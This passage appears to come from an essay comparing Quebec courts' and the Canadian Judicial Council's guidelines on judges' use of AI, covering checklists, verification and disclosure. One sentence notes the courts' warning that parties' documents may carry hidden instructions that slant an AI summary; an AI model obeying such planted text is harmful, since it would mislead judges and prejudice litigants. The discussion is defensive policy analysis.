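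The checklist also covers one planned use at a time. A judge could ask for a chronology, then a descriptive summary, then a search for every mention of the release, and approve each separately. Unlike the Commission, the Quebec courts have no rule for assessing these uses together. Their broad test of effect might cover the combination, but nothing prompts the judge to consider it.

The courts' main safeguard is that a judge must verify everything the AI produces against her notes, the recording or the original document. The guidelines acknowledge that this can cancel out the time saved. These checks catch false statements more easily than omissions. The courts also warn that the parties' documents may contain hidden instructions that affect the AI's output, so a party could slant an otherwise neutral summary.

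For now, judges could hardly use AI on a file like the woman's, because Quebec's courts have no approved AI tool of their own and judges should not enter confidential or identifiable information into outside ones. The lawyer Dmitry Shniger complains in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) that the courts list prohibitions without explaining proper use. That criticism is a little harsh, given the checklist, but a worked example of a permitted summary would help.

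The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federal judiciary, is more encouraging. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the second edition of its AI guidelines, from 20 October 2026, urges judges to use AI to support the administration of justice, within limits. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Sorting by task is easy to follow, but a judge who combines several appropriate uses on one file still has to consider their joint effect.

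Under the council's guidelines, a judge doesn't usually have to disclose her own use of AI, just as she doesn't have to disclose help from a law clerk or a spell checker. Courts, however, must be open about which tools they use, how they have evaluated them and what safeguards apply. The comparison with a clerk is reasonable for one judge and one case, but less so for a whole court that shares one summarizer.

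The duty on institutions is therefore the more important of the two. A court could meet it by publishing how often its summarizer omits facts that favor each side. A litigant would then know how the tool performs in general, but might still not know whether the judge had used it on her testimony.
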